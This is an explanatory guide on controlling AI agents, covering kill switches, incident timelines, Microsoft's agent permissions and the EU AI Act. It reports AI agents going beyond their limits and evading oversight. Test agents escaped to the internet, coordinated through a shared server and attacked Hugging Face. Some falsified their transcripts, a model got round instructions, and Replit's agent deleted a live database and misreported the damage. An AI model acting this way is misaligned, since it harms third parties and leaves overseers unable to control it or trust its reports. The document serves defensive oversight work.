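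The payments example supports much of what Garman says, although AWS sells the kind of engineering he recommends and announced new controls for agents at its conference the following week. The circuit breaker described earlier automatically pauses the agent when payments to one supplier pass €50,000 in an hour. A hijacked agent sending €4,900 at a time would exceed that limit with its eleventh payment, less than three minutes into the attack and before the five-minute alarm sounded. The company would lose about €54,000 instead of €1.5 million.

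The usual argument for a kill switch is that such limits can fail. An attacker could keep every total below the limit by dividing the payments among 50 suppliers whose account numbers had already been changed. In TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, Richard Wainwright of Okta says that everyone wants a "big red button" for rogue agents, and hopes that a British cybersecurity bill will address kill switches. Okta sells identity software, so he too has a commercial interest. The NCSC, which has no products to sell, asks for both kinds of protection. It warns in its advice on sandboxes that agents may discover weaknesses in them, and its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said in an NCSC statement that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough".

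Garman's comparison also suggests that a kill switch, like an emergency brake, is most useful if it still works when the main controls have failed. If the accounts agent has found a way round the payment gateway, a kill switch that works only through that gateway will fail as well. The company needs at least one way to stop payments that does not rely on the gateway, such as an arrangement for the accounts manager to phone the bank and have it freeze the agent's access.

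## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about detection and stopping

In the payments example, 80% of the delay came after the manager had decided to stop the agent. In the attack on Hugging Face, 98% of the delay came before the alarm that led to the stop. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the test agents' renewed access to the internet to 00:06 on 8 July. The alarm sounded at 12:03 on 19 July, and staff began ending the tests at 17:37 that day. Earlier detection could therefore have saved days, compared with hours for a faster kill switch.

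### The dates of the main incidents

A dash marks a missing date or interval.

| Case | Conduct began | Who noticed, and when | Time to notice | First stop | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model evades limits | – | OpenAI | – | access to the model | limited access, several weeks before 20 July |
| OpenAI agents exchange messages through a shared server | 12 May | an internal team, about 26 May | 14 days | the server, 5 July | tests, 7 July |
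| OpenAI test agents reach the internet again | 8 July | security software, 19 July | 11.5 days | the tests, 19 July | other work case by case; research model withdrawn |
| The same agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI, 20 July | up to 2 days; 9 days | Hugging Face cuts their access, 13 July | – |
| OpenAI agent accesses an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, August | 44 to 74 days | – | – |
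| Anthropic's models enter outside systems during tests | April | Anthropic, by 30 July | up to 4 months | some tests and training | – |
| OpenAI research model reaches the internet | 20 September | OpenAI, apparently the same day | a day or less | frontier training, 20 September | 1 October |
| Replit's agent deletes a live database | July 2025 | the user, July 2025 | – | – | data restored |

These cases can't show how often controls fail, because companies rarely publish the incidents that their controls prevented, although Anthropic has described some actions that auto mode blocked among its own staff. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to open the most serious incidents to deeper, ideally independent, investigation and to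 keep systematic incident logs, without which nobody outside the companies can calculate a failure rate.

Some of the agents also had fewer safeguards than customers' agents do. To measure what the models could do without them, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. In preliminary experiments after the attack, running the models with Codex's usual instructions and software reduced their tendency to break into systems outside their task to less than 1% of its earlier level. An accounts agent in ordinary use would probably behave better than the test agents. The delays depended largely on how OpenAI had organised its staff, alarms and accounts, so they are more relevant to other companies.

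### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI designed this model to work alone for very long periods. In one internal test, staff told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. But the public benchmark it was working on included instructions to submit results on GitHub. After trying for an hour, the model got past its restrictions and submitted them there. Earlier models had given up at that point.

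OpenAI quickly closed the submission but could not withdraw the method, because other participants had already seen it. They used it in record-setting entries of their own.

OpenAI paused access to the model but does not say when, or who made the decision. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from the failures it had observed and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs. It also added the monitor described earlier, which checks whole sequences of actions.

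One action that the new safeguards missed in the replay test described earlier was a command to end every program the model had permission to end on its machine. OpenAI rated it low severity, but it did no harm only because it timed out. On a machine that also ran a company's payment software, the same command could have stopped all payments, so a company should grade such misses by what its own agents can reach.

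On 20 July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. The same day, its staff found evidence that agents in its cybersecurity tests had attacked Hugging Face. The new monitor had not covered those tests.

### What the records contained

During the attack, one of OpenAI's own servers held plenty of evidence of what the agents were doing. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they could all reach this server, which supplied software packages, and they used it as a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

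Establishing which agent had done what was harder, partly because many test environments had logged in to the server with the same credential until early July. Some agents also falsified parts of their own transcripts. METR found false tool results in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. These falsifications were all small experiments and easy to spot.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless METR was reading a different record.

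Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events without knowing which model was responsible. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company analysed its logs with an open model on its own hardware because the safeguards of commercial AI services could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. A company that plans to use an AI service during an emergency should check beforehand that the service will accept real attack logs.

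On 20 July, the two companies linked the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI's announcement came five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

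### Who noticed

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble long before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security program detected a scan of the internal network, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test. They investigated again on 5 July because the agents' heavy traffic had made the package server unavailable, and found that someone had taken administrator control of it.

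Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure both to see the signs and to act on them. OpenAI's account adds that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. Detection was therefore delayed partly because what other staff already knew was slow to reach those leaders.

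The alarms in June and July came from ordinary security and system monitoring. OpenAI also had AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they did not cover every run in which a model used tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes this gap. OpenAI now requires the monitors for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

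OpenAI claims the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since METR found that the agents discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and gives no false-positive rate. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, which they did not do in June.

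No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task. OpenAI also found that agents became more likely to use the board the longer they worked. For the accounts agent, the equivalent of an unsolved task is an invoice that matches no order. Giving the agent an easy way to pass such an invoice to a clerk may prevent more trouble than another alarm would.

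Other incidents took longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and OpenAI knew of this in August. The company has been reviewing its models' past activity since the Hugging Face attack. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Many of those cases may have been minor, but the number suggests the published incidents are a small part of the total.

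Anthropic had similar trouble with its own cybersecurity tests, and disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had breached three organizations during them. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

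### Decisions to let the agents continue

After the alarm of 27 June, the staff on call knew that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other systems. They advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. The agents were supposed to be hacking, so a network scan may have looked like part of the exercise.

OpenAI's new rule, which makes a pause the default after 30 minutes, might not have changed the decision in June. The alarm was accurate, but someone who thought the scan was part of the test could still have dismissed it. Staff need a written definition of what is outside the test, such as any contact with a system not on the test's list. OpenAI is preparing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

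The rule would probably have made a large difference on 19 July. A pause at 12:33 would have come five hours before staff began stopping the tests. During that time, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring software. They also took control of a machine outside their test environment.

Deciding whom to tell can cause a separate delay. OpenAI reported the Medicare access to the Australian government on 10 September, at least 10 and possibly as many as 40 days after learning of it. OpenAI's new response plan will specify who can pause work, isolate systems, notify affected organisations and approve a restart.

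### Stopping every copy

OpenAI's stop came too late to end the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents' runs had ended at the same time early on 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. METR does not know why the runs ended, so the drop can't be credited to any control. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

The shutdown inside OpenAI took ten days. During the first night, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 sections of the server that the agents had used for messages. They blocked all new runs of the test on 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives.

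On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model. The next day, staff shut down another version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic. A complete registry of running models might have helped them find it sooner.

On 19 July, agents based on a different model regained administrator control of the package server by using files that earlier agents had left there. Ending a run is therefore not enough if the next agent can read the files from that run.

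OpenAI is now developing a tool that can halt tests throughout the company by type of agent, workload or test.

### Conditions for a restart

The restart on 7 July was the least successful. Staff had taken the package server offline two days earlier. They then rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new test environments and blocked the routes the agents had used. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, which suggested that the repair was working, but agents were on the internet again within about a day of the tests resuming.

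The accounts department tested its new rule on the original forged invoice before restarting its agent. That test is reasonable when the main danger is a repeat of the same mistake, but inadequate for an agent that will look for another route once the first is blocked.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused work in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, and examined each workload separately before letting it resume. It required stronger isolation from the internet and other systems for high-risk work. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

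These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Staff seem to have reacted within a day, compared with eleven and a half days in July. The faster reaction is encouraging, but this is one case, and an agent with less access may have been easier to contain.

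OpenAI said it resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, ending the September pause, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it barred internet access and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new approach as "building an offline world".

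OpenAI also had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environment. The agents escaped from isolated machines, reached the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used, then resumed training. This is a much better test than repeating the original failure, because the agents were free to look for new routes. OpenAI concluded that there was no route agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". There may still be a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would detect.

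OpenAI itself decided that its conditions had been met, even though each day of the pause delayed its own models. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after the restart.

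### The missing gate at Replit

A well-known case outside the laboratories occurred in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the programming agent of Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and companies.

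The freeze was only text in the conversation, and the agent still had access to delete live data. An approval gate in front of the live database would have held the command until Lemkin answered. A rule that blocked all changes during a freeze would have been simpler still, since it would not have depended on his attention. Faster monitoring would have made little difference, because the deletion was complete before there was anything to notice.

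The agent also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, but he restored it using Replit's rollback function. After an incident, people should check the backups themselves instead of relying on the agent's account of the damage. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. An agent working on the development database can then still delete the wrong data, but the live application keeps running.

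## Who may create agents, and what review they must pass

Replit's agent could delete a live database because it already had access to it when the run began. Someone has to decide in advance who may build an agent, what it can access, and who reviews it before other people rely on it. Microsoft publishes detailed instructions on these decisions for companies that use its products. Its Agent Builder, part of Microsoft 365 Copilot, lets an office worker make a simple agent by describing it, while Copilot Studio is for building more capable agents that can act in other systems.

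### Five separate permissions

A company that gives an employee "access to agents" may be granting up to five permissions: to use an agent, create one, connect it to data, share it with colleagues, and publish it to the whole organisation. A clerk who asks the accounts agent whether an invoice has gone out needs only permission to use it. Microsoft's *Manage user access and permissions for agents* gives the example of an HR department where everyone uses a recruiting agent, but only two employees have the licence and role needed to change and republish it.

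| Permission | Main control in Microsoft's products | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Use | a setting that admits all users, some or none | all users have access by default |
| Create | a Copilot Studio licence and a role in a particular environment | employees may start free trials unless an administrator blocks them |
| Connect to data | a list of permitted connectors | a maker can still create an agent and keep it as a draft |
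| Share | limits on who may share, and with whom | Agent Builder lets everyone share with the whole organisation by default |
| Publish | an administrator's approval | a maker can share an agent by link without it |

Microsoft's *Implement a zoned governance strategy* lists controls for environments and connectors. An environment is a container with its own data, makers and security settings, and a connector is a ready-made link to another system, such as an email service. A company could let every employee build agents in an environment whose connectors reach only calendars and documents, and keep the payment connector in a second environment that only four programmers can enter. An employee with a licence but no role in the second environment then couldn't build a payment agent there.

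The built-in roles don't separate all five permissions. According to Microsoft, an Editor in Copilot Studio can edit, configure, share and publish an agent, while a Viewer can only chat with it. A clerk who needs to correct one sentence in the accounts agent's instructions would therefore also be able to publish the agent. A company can separate these permissions with a release pipeline, software that moves an agent into a shared environment only after someone approves it.

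New sharing limits don't undo existing sharing. If a company bans organisation-wide sharing in June, an agent that someone shared with everyone in May stays available until somebody changes its sharing by hand. In Copilot Studio, the limits also apply only to agents that require users to log in, so the company needs a separate rule against agents that anyone can open.

According to Microsoft, a maker who shares an agent with particular colleagues can also share the files it uses. If the maker later removes a colleague's access to the agent, that colleague still has access to the files.

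### Microsoft's three zones

Microsoft recommends dividing agents into three zones, with stricter controls as the possible harm grows.

| | Personal | Team | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds | any employee | trained makers approved by the IT department, with a coach | professional developers |
| What the agent may do | read what its user can already open | a wider range of actions | critical work for the whole organisation |
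| Who may use it | its maker | other teams and departments | the whole organisation |
| Main protection | fixed limits | review managed by the IT department | the organisation's full release process and strongest security |

The personal zone uses limits instead of review. An agent there can only read, has no more access than its user, and stays private, so a badly built one mostly affects the person who built it. Bhusal and Meer (2026), two Microsoft employees, add in their presentation *Agent Lifecycle Management and Governance* that a company can automatically send each new maker to a personal environment with sharing turned off.

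The accounts agent belongs in the professional zone even if only three people use it, because it can send €10 million in a day. A company that sorted agents by number of users would put it in the wrong zone.

The three zones are advice, and Microsoft's default settings are looser. A new agent in Agent Builder is private at first, but its maker can share it with the whole organisation unless an administrator changes the setting. If a company adopts the zones without changing that setting, makers in the personal zone can still share their agents with everyone.

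### What an administrator approves

To list an agent in the company's catalogue, the maker submits it to an administrator, who sees the agent's description, maker, data and tools and either publishes or rejects it. The maker of a rejected Copilot Studio agent can change it and resubmit it. According to Microsoft, only two administrator roles can approve requests, although others can see pending ones.

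The approval covers only the catalogue version. The maker of an Agent Builder agent keeps a separate shared version and can keep changing it without review. Under the default sharing setting, the maker can therefore send the whole company a link to a version that no administrator has seen. Microsoft's *Publish and share your new agent* describes a similar distinction in Teams, its chat and meeting program, where publishing an agent to the organisation requires an administrator but adding it to a team does not. If one team contains most of the company's staff, an agent added to that team can reach most of the company without an administrator's involvement.

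Administrators can also approve agents carelessly. A training exercise in Microsoft's *Discover and Govern Agents* has the administrator offer an IT helpdesk agent to all users, install it for them, accept the default security template and click "Next" on the page that lists the agent's permissions. The exercise is only meant to teach the interface, but the experiments on human approval suggest that an administrator with 40 requests waiting might click through a real request in much the same way. Asking the approver to write down the most harmful thing the agent could do would make the permissions page harder to skip.

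Reltio, which sells data-management software, adds a check on tools. A maker needs an author role, an approver with permission to publish must release the agent, and the agent's tools must come from a catalogue the customer has approved. The catalogue lets a company examine a payment tool once instead of every time someone builds an agent that uses it. In Reltio's instructions, however, the author role includes permission to publish, so a customer should check whether makers can approve their own agents.

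Anthropic's Claude Code relies more on central rules that apply to each action, whoever starts the agent. This suits programmers, who may start several agents a day for short jobs and could not wait for a review of each.

### An identity before any review

Copilot Studio gives a new agent an identity in Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts for people and software, as soon as a maker creates the agent (Microsoft, *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*). Nobody has reviewed the agent at that point.

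During 2026, Microsoft made Entra identities the default for new Copilot Studio agents. An early version of Microsoft's *Automatically create Entra agent identities for Copilot Studio agents (preview)* describes an optional feature that administrators had to turn on. Microsoft says it began creating identities automatically for all new agents on 18 March. In June, customers could still opt out for an environment, but Microsoft called this temporary. The consultancy Simform reports that the option disappeared in July. It also says that the identities first appeared in May, which conflicts with Microsoft's date, so administrators should check their own settings.

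The early identity has little power of its own. Copilot Studio attaches connector permissions only when the maker publishes the agent, and nobody at the customer's company, not even an administrator, can generate login tokens for the identity. Microsoft explains that an agent also needs a user account with suitable roles to reach Dataverse, the company's database for business applications. The early identity seems more useful than dangerous, because it puts a draft in the directory under a named person. The draft may still be able to reach data through the maker's own login during testing, so connector rules need to be in place before anyone starts building.

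An incomplete list of permissions is a bigger problem for the reviewer. Microsoft says that the permissions shown on the identity don't include access through custom connectors, MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents in a common format) or direct connections to web services. The accounts agent would probably reach the bank in one of these ways. A reviewer who looked only at the identity might see that the agent can read email but miss that it can make payments.

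Conditional Access, which lets a company refuse a login because of its location or risk, has a similar gap. It applies to the connector permissions on a Copilot Studio agent's identity only when the agent runs in Teams. An agent on the company's website depends on the connector rules instead.

In Foundry, Microsoft's product for professional developers, unpublished agents share their project's identity, according to an unofficial copy of Microsoft's documentation. A published agent gets its own identity, and someone has to grant its permissions again. This is inconvenient for developers, but it gives their company a chance to check whether the agent needs each permission.

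### The accounts agent from request to release

The request for the accounts agent could fit on one page:

| Item | Entry | Reason to send it back |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | accounts manager, with the supervisor as deputy | nobody covers the owner's holidays |
| Purpose | pay invoices that match delivered orders | "help the accounts department" |
| Data | invoice inbox, orders and supplier file, all read-only | access to every finance document |
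| Tools | look up an order; send a payment of up to €5,000, or ask for approval above that | a tool that can also change account numbers |
| Test results | past invoices and forged ones, with every mistake listed | only examples the maker chose |
| Stop procedure | who can stop it, how long the last drill took, who pays urgent invoices meanwhile | "contact IT" |
| Approvers | finance director and security officer | either of them built the agent |

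The maker builds the agent in a separate environment connected to an imitation bank, then replays 2,000 past invoices and 60 forged ones. Even if the agent pays none of the forgeries, its true failure rate on similar forgeries could still be as high as about 5% at the 95% confidence level, so the rule that checks account numbers has to stay in place. The reviewers also need to know how many good invoices the agent refused.

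Copilot Studio's automated tests were in public preview in April. Bhusal and Meer explain that makers can write the test questions, import them, take them from real use or have a model generate them, and can compare scores across versions. An agent may give a good answer about an invoice and still pay the wrong account, so reviewers should check its payments in the simulated bank's log.

The finance director then judges the purpose and limits, and the security officer judges the access and the stop procedure. In Copilot Studio, the agent's owner automatically becomes its sponsor, the person accountable for it. If a programmer built the accounts agent, the company has to make the accounts manager its sponsor before release.

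When a new agent replaces an older one, Microsoft recommends running both for 10 to 14 days where possible. If both agents made payments, they would pay every supplier twice. The new agent should therefore only propose payments during the trial, and a clerk can compare its proposals with what the old agent paid. After that, the new agent might make 50 payments a day, each approved by a person, before it takes on the full 2,000.

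### Changes that need a new review

Every update to an Agent Builder agent in the company catalogue needs a new submission and a new review, according to Microsoft's *Submit agent to the Agent Store from Agent Builder*. The rule is simple and leaves no room for argument, but it puts spelling corrections in the same queue as new data sources. If a company has 300 such agents, each with one update a month, reviews of 20 minutes would take 100 hours a month. It could save much of that time by grading the changes:

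| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Spelling or a new icon | record it |
| Instructions or model | run the tests again, and call a reviewer if the results get worse |
| New tool or data source, higher limit, more users, or the right to start other agents | full review |
| New owner | the new owner confirms the purpose, limits and stop procedure |
| Serious incident | restrict the agent at once, and hold a full review before restoring access |
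| A year since the last review | full review |

Makers should not classify their own changes, because they have a reason to call every change small. Software can compare the old and new lists of tools, data and users, but it is worse at judging changes to instructions. Deleting "matched" from "pay matched invoices", for example, changes one word but removes the agent's main safeguard, so even a small change to the instructions should lead to new tests.

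An agent can also change without an update from its maker, because the company that supplies the model may replace it or a connector may gain new functions. In Copilot Studio, a maker can give an agent a whole connector or only particular operations. Microsoft says that an agent with the whole connector can use any operation it offers, presumably including those added later. Selecting individual operations prevents the agent from gaining new ones this way, and running the tests every month can catch changes in the model.

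### Earning and losing access

Suppose the accounts agent has made no known mistakes, and its owner asks to raise its limit from €5,000 to €10,000. Of the 200 payments a day that now need approval, 150 are below €10,000, and they average €7,500. A two-minute review costs €1.33 if the reviewer's time costs €40 an hour. If reviewers would catch every mistake, and each missed mistake would lose the whole payment, dropping the review saves money only when the error rate is below

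1.33 ÷ 7,500 = 0.018%, or about one payment in 5,600.

After *n* payments without an error, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. The company would therefore need about 17,000 correct payments of this size, which takes 113 working days. If reviewers catch only half of the mistakes, their work is worth half as much and 56 working days are enough, so a month without errors is too short in either case.

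The record also has to cover the kinds of cases the agent will handle. Thousands of correct €300 payments provide little evidence that it will handle €7,500 payments correctly. If the agent has never received a forged invoice, its record doesn't show how it would handle one, so the company should plant some forgeries. Suppliers may take weeks to complain, so the company doesn't yet know whether last week's payments were correct. When the company changes the agent's model, it should start the count again.

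A company can reduce an agent's access much faster than it can expand it. If the agent pays one forged invoice, the software can start requiring approvals again the same minute, because a few hours of extra reviews do little harm compared with a second fraud. Microsoft sells an automatic version of this in Entra, which, according to the software vendor AdminDroid, evaluates agents' activity, lists those that may be compromised, and lets a company block or restrict them through Conditional Access. The new licences began rolling out in July 2026. For a Copilot Studio agent outside Teams, a company should test whether such a block stops the connector calls.

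### Departed owners and unused agents

An agent should also lose access when its owner leaves, because nobody may be left to answer its alarms. Simform describes a finance manager who builds an agent and later resigns. The company disables her account, but the agent keeps running under her name. Microsoft's overview says that responsibility passes automatically to the owner's manager. Simform found that this happens only if an administrator has set up a workflow for it and the directory lists a manager for the owner.

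Microsoft offers administrators a rule that finds Agent Builder agents without an owner and transfers them in bulk to the previous owner's manager. Administrators can also reassign Copilot Studio agents, but Microsoft does not support reassigning shared agents from its other tools this way.

A transfer records the manager as the new owner, but the manager may never have heard of the agent. The company could therefore pause an inherited agent unless the new owner confirms within two weeks that it is still needed. The accounts agent should pass to its deputy owner at once, since suppliers can't wait two weeks. A new owner also receives the files that the previous owner uploaded, so the company should check them before the transfer.

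Finding unused agents is easier than deciding what to do with them. In its advice on replacing older Copilot Studio agents, Microsoft treats 30 days without a login, no active conversations and draft status as signs that an agent can be removed. The 30-day period is based on how long Entra keeps login records by default, not on evidence about how people use agents. An agent that prepares the annual accounts would look abandoned within a few months, even though it will be needed again the next year. It is safer to ask the owner, then suspend the agent for a while, and delete it only if nobody objects.

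In Microsoft's procedure for removing the older agents, the administrator first copies the identity's details, permissions and history. The administrator then unpublishes or deletes the agent, removes its permissions and secrets, and deletes the identity, which can be recovered for 30 days. Deleting an Agent Builder agent is permanent and also erases its files, so after an incident the company has to save the evidence before deleting the agent.

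Blocking an agent is reversible but may not stop it everywhere. Microsoft says that when an administrator blocks an agent made with SharePoint (Microsoft's document-sharing service) or Foundry, the agent becomes unavailable only in Copilot Chat. If other software also calls the agent, the administrator's company still has to withdraw the agent's credentials, as in an emergency stop.

### Agents missing from the registry

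Microsoft's agent registry lists agents from its own tools and from connected outside platforms. It shows administrators which requests are waiting, which agents have no owner and which carry serious security risks. On 1 May 2026 Microsoft began moving this inventory into Agent 365, its product for managing agents (Microsoft, *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365*, 2026). Microsoft says the registry shows drafts from Copilot Studio but not from Agent Builder, Foundry or SharePoint.

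An employee can also install an agent on a laptop without using any of these tools. Agent 365 has a "Shadow AI" page that lists devices running OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers, and lets administrators block it. Microsoft was extending the page to cover other programs, including Claude Code. The list probably doesn't include employees' private laptops.

Simform, citing Microsoft's earnings call, reports that Agent 365 had nearly 40 million registered agents two months after its launch. That figure doesn't measure how many agents were unregistered.

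The surveys that vendors quote, like the Saviynt survey mentioned earlier, show worry or weak controls but don't count unregistered agents. Bhusal and Meer cite a 2023 study of generative AI in general by the media company ISMG, with 400 respondents, in which 80% of leaders named leaks of sensitive data as their main concern. They also cite Microsoft's own 2024 data security index, in which 84% wanted more confidence in finding and managing the data that goes into AI applications.

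A company can estimate how many agents it has, including unregistered ones, by comparing two independent lists. For example, if the registry contains 200 agents, a scan of network traffic finds 150, and 120 appear on both lists, the registry covers 80% of the agents that the scan found. If it also covers 80% of all agents, the company has 250, of which 50 are unregistered, including 20 that appear on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because someone who avoids the registry may also use a connection that the scan doesn't cover. Expense claims for AI subscriptions would make a useful third list.

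A registry will be more complete if agents can't work without an entry in it. When Microsoft changed its registration system, its *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026) warned on 1 May that agents not re-registered by 15 June would stop working. Six weeks is enough for an owner who reads such notices. But if an agent's owner had left the company, the company might not have known about the problem until the agent stopped, so ownerless agents need attention before a deadline like this.

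### Agents that create other agents

Software can also have permission to create identities for agents. When a company adds an agent product to its Microsoft Entra directory, the product may receive a *blueprint principal*, an account that has this permission. Microsoft's documentation for its Chinese cloud service gives a limit of 250 identities per account. Administrators can't revoke the permission to create identities, though they can disable or remove the whole account.

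An employee who accepts the consent screen when first signing in to another company's agent could allow that company's software to create 250 identities, unless their employer's consent rules prevent it. The new identities don't automatically get user accounts. An administrator must grant permission to create those accounts and can revoke it.

Copilot Studio's blueprint is exempt from the limit of 250, but each identity still counts towards the directory's total. The usual maximum is 50,000 entries, or 300,000 for a company with a verified web domain, and only 95% of that is usable. Simform warns that abandoned drafts could fill the directory of a company with 1,200 employees. At the 50,000 limit, with 10,000 other entries, each employee would have to leave about 31 drafts behind. Software that created a new agent for every invoice would fill the same space much sooner, in 19 days at 2,000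 invoices a day.

Should a sub-agent ever have more access than its parent? If the parent creates it, the answer should be no. Write *A* for the set of actions that each is allowed to take:

*A*(sub-agent) ⊆ *A*(parent) ∩ *A*(user)

The sub-agent may do only what both the parent and the user behind it may do. Otherwise the accounts agent could get around its €5,000 limit by creating a helper with a limit of €20,000. Garman's principle that an agent should have at most its operator's permissions is the same rule one level up.

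The formula does not cover totals. If the accounts agent may pay one supplier up to €50,000 an hour and creates ten sub-agents with the same limit, the eleven together could pay it €550,000 an hour. They have to share one limit, just as they have to share a spending budget. It is also sensible to bar sub-agents from creating agents by default, because if every agent may create ten others, one agent can have 1,110 descendants after three generations.

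A sub-agent's access should also end when its job does. Microsoft similarly ties the user accounts that some agents have for email and files to their parent agents. The link can't be changed, and deleting the parent deletes the account.

Calling an existing agent is different from creating one. The accounts agent reads emails from strangers, so it would be safer without the bank password. It could send each payment request to a payment agent that holds the password and has passed its own review. The payment agent is meant to have more access than its caller, but it must check the account number, the limit and any approval itself. If it relies on the accounts agent to check them, a forged invoice that gets past the accounts agent will still be paid.

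### Central approval or open creation

Central approval should reduce the number of unknown agents if employees use it. Suppose a company receives 30 requests a week and its reviewers can handle 20. After 13 weeks, the backlog is 130 requests, and a new request waits six and a half weeks for review. An employee who could build the same agent in an afternoon with a private account then has a good reason to bypass approval.

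Strict blocking can also lead programmers to work around it. Microsoft (2025) turned on agent identities by default for all its customers and explained how to disable them. Simform reports that Microsoft's own guidance warns that teams may use ordinary application accounts instead if all agent identities are blocked. The security team would then find the agents harder to recognise.

Letting anyone build agents within fixed limits avoids most of the review queue. A clerk can build an agent that summarises their own inbox, and nobody needs to review it if it can't send anything or reach other people's data. But a mistake in the limits affects every agent at once. For example, if a company leaves Microsoft's default sharing setting unchanged, thousands of unreviewed agents can reach the whole company.

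Enforcing limits can also cost money. Some of the controls require Agent 365, for which Simform gives a list price of $15 per user per month. For 600 users, that is $108,000 a year, regardless of how many agents they build.

Neither Microsoft nor Simform gives incident rates for the two approaches. A company that measures its own could easily undercount agent incidents under central approval, because it may record those involving hidden agents as ordinary human error. Suppose it counts three incidents a year under central approval and five after letting everyone create agents. If employees also caused four incidents with hidden agents under central approval, the real comparison is seven against five. Companies should therefore record in each incident report whether an agent took part, who created it and whether it was registered.

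The incidents at OpenAI and Replit give some indirect evidence about the value of restricting who may create agents. OpenAI's own staff had launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so stricter rules on who may create agents would probably not have prevented the attack, but tighter limits on what the agents could reach might have. The same applies to Replit's agent, which was also doing authorised work.

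This favours letting anyone create private agents that only read, while requiring central review for any agent that can move money, change shared records or contact outsiders. Reviewers can then spend their time on agents like the one in accounts. If the clerk later wants the inbox agent to send replies, the request has to go through central review, because the agent would be getting a new tool that can contact outsiders.

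## What laws and official guidance require

As of November 2026, the European Union has a law requiring that people be able to halt certain AI systems, but that requirement does not apply until December 2027. The main US bills on kill switches are still before Congress. Governments have also published detailed advice on agents, but most companies are not required to follow it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

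The EU's AI Act sets its strictest general rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions;
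- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

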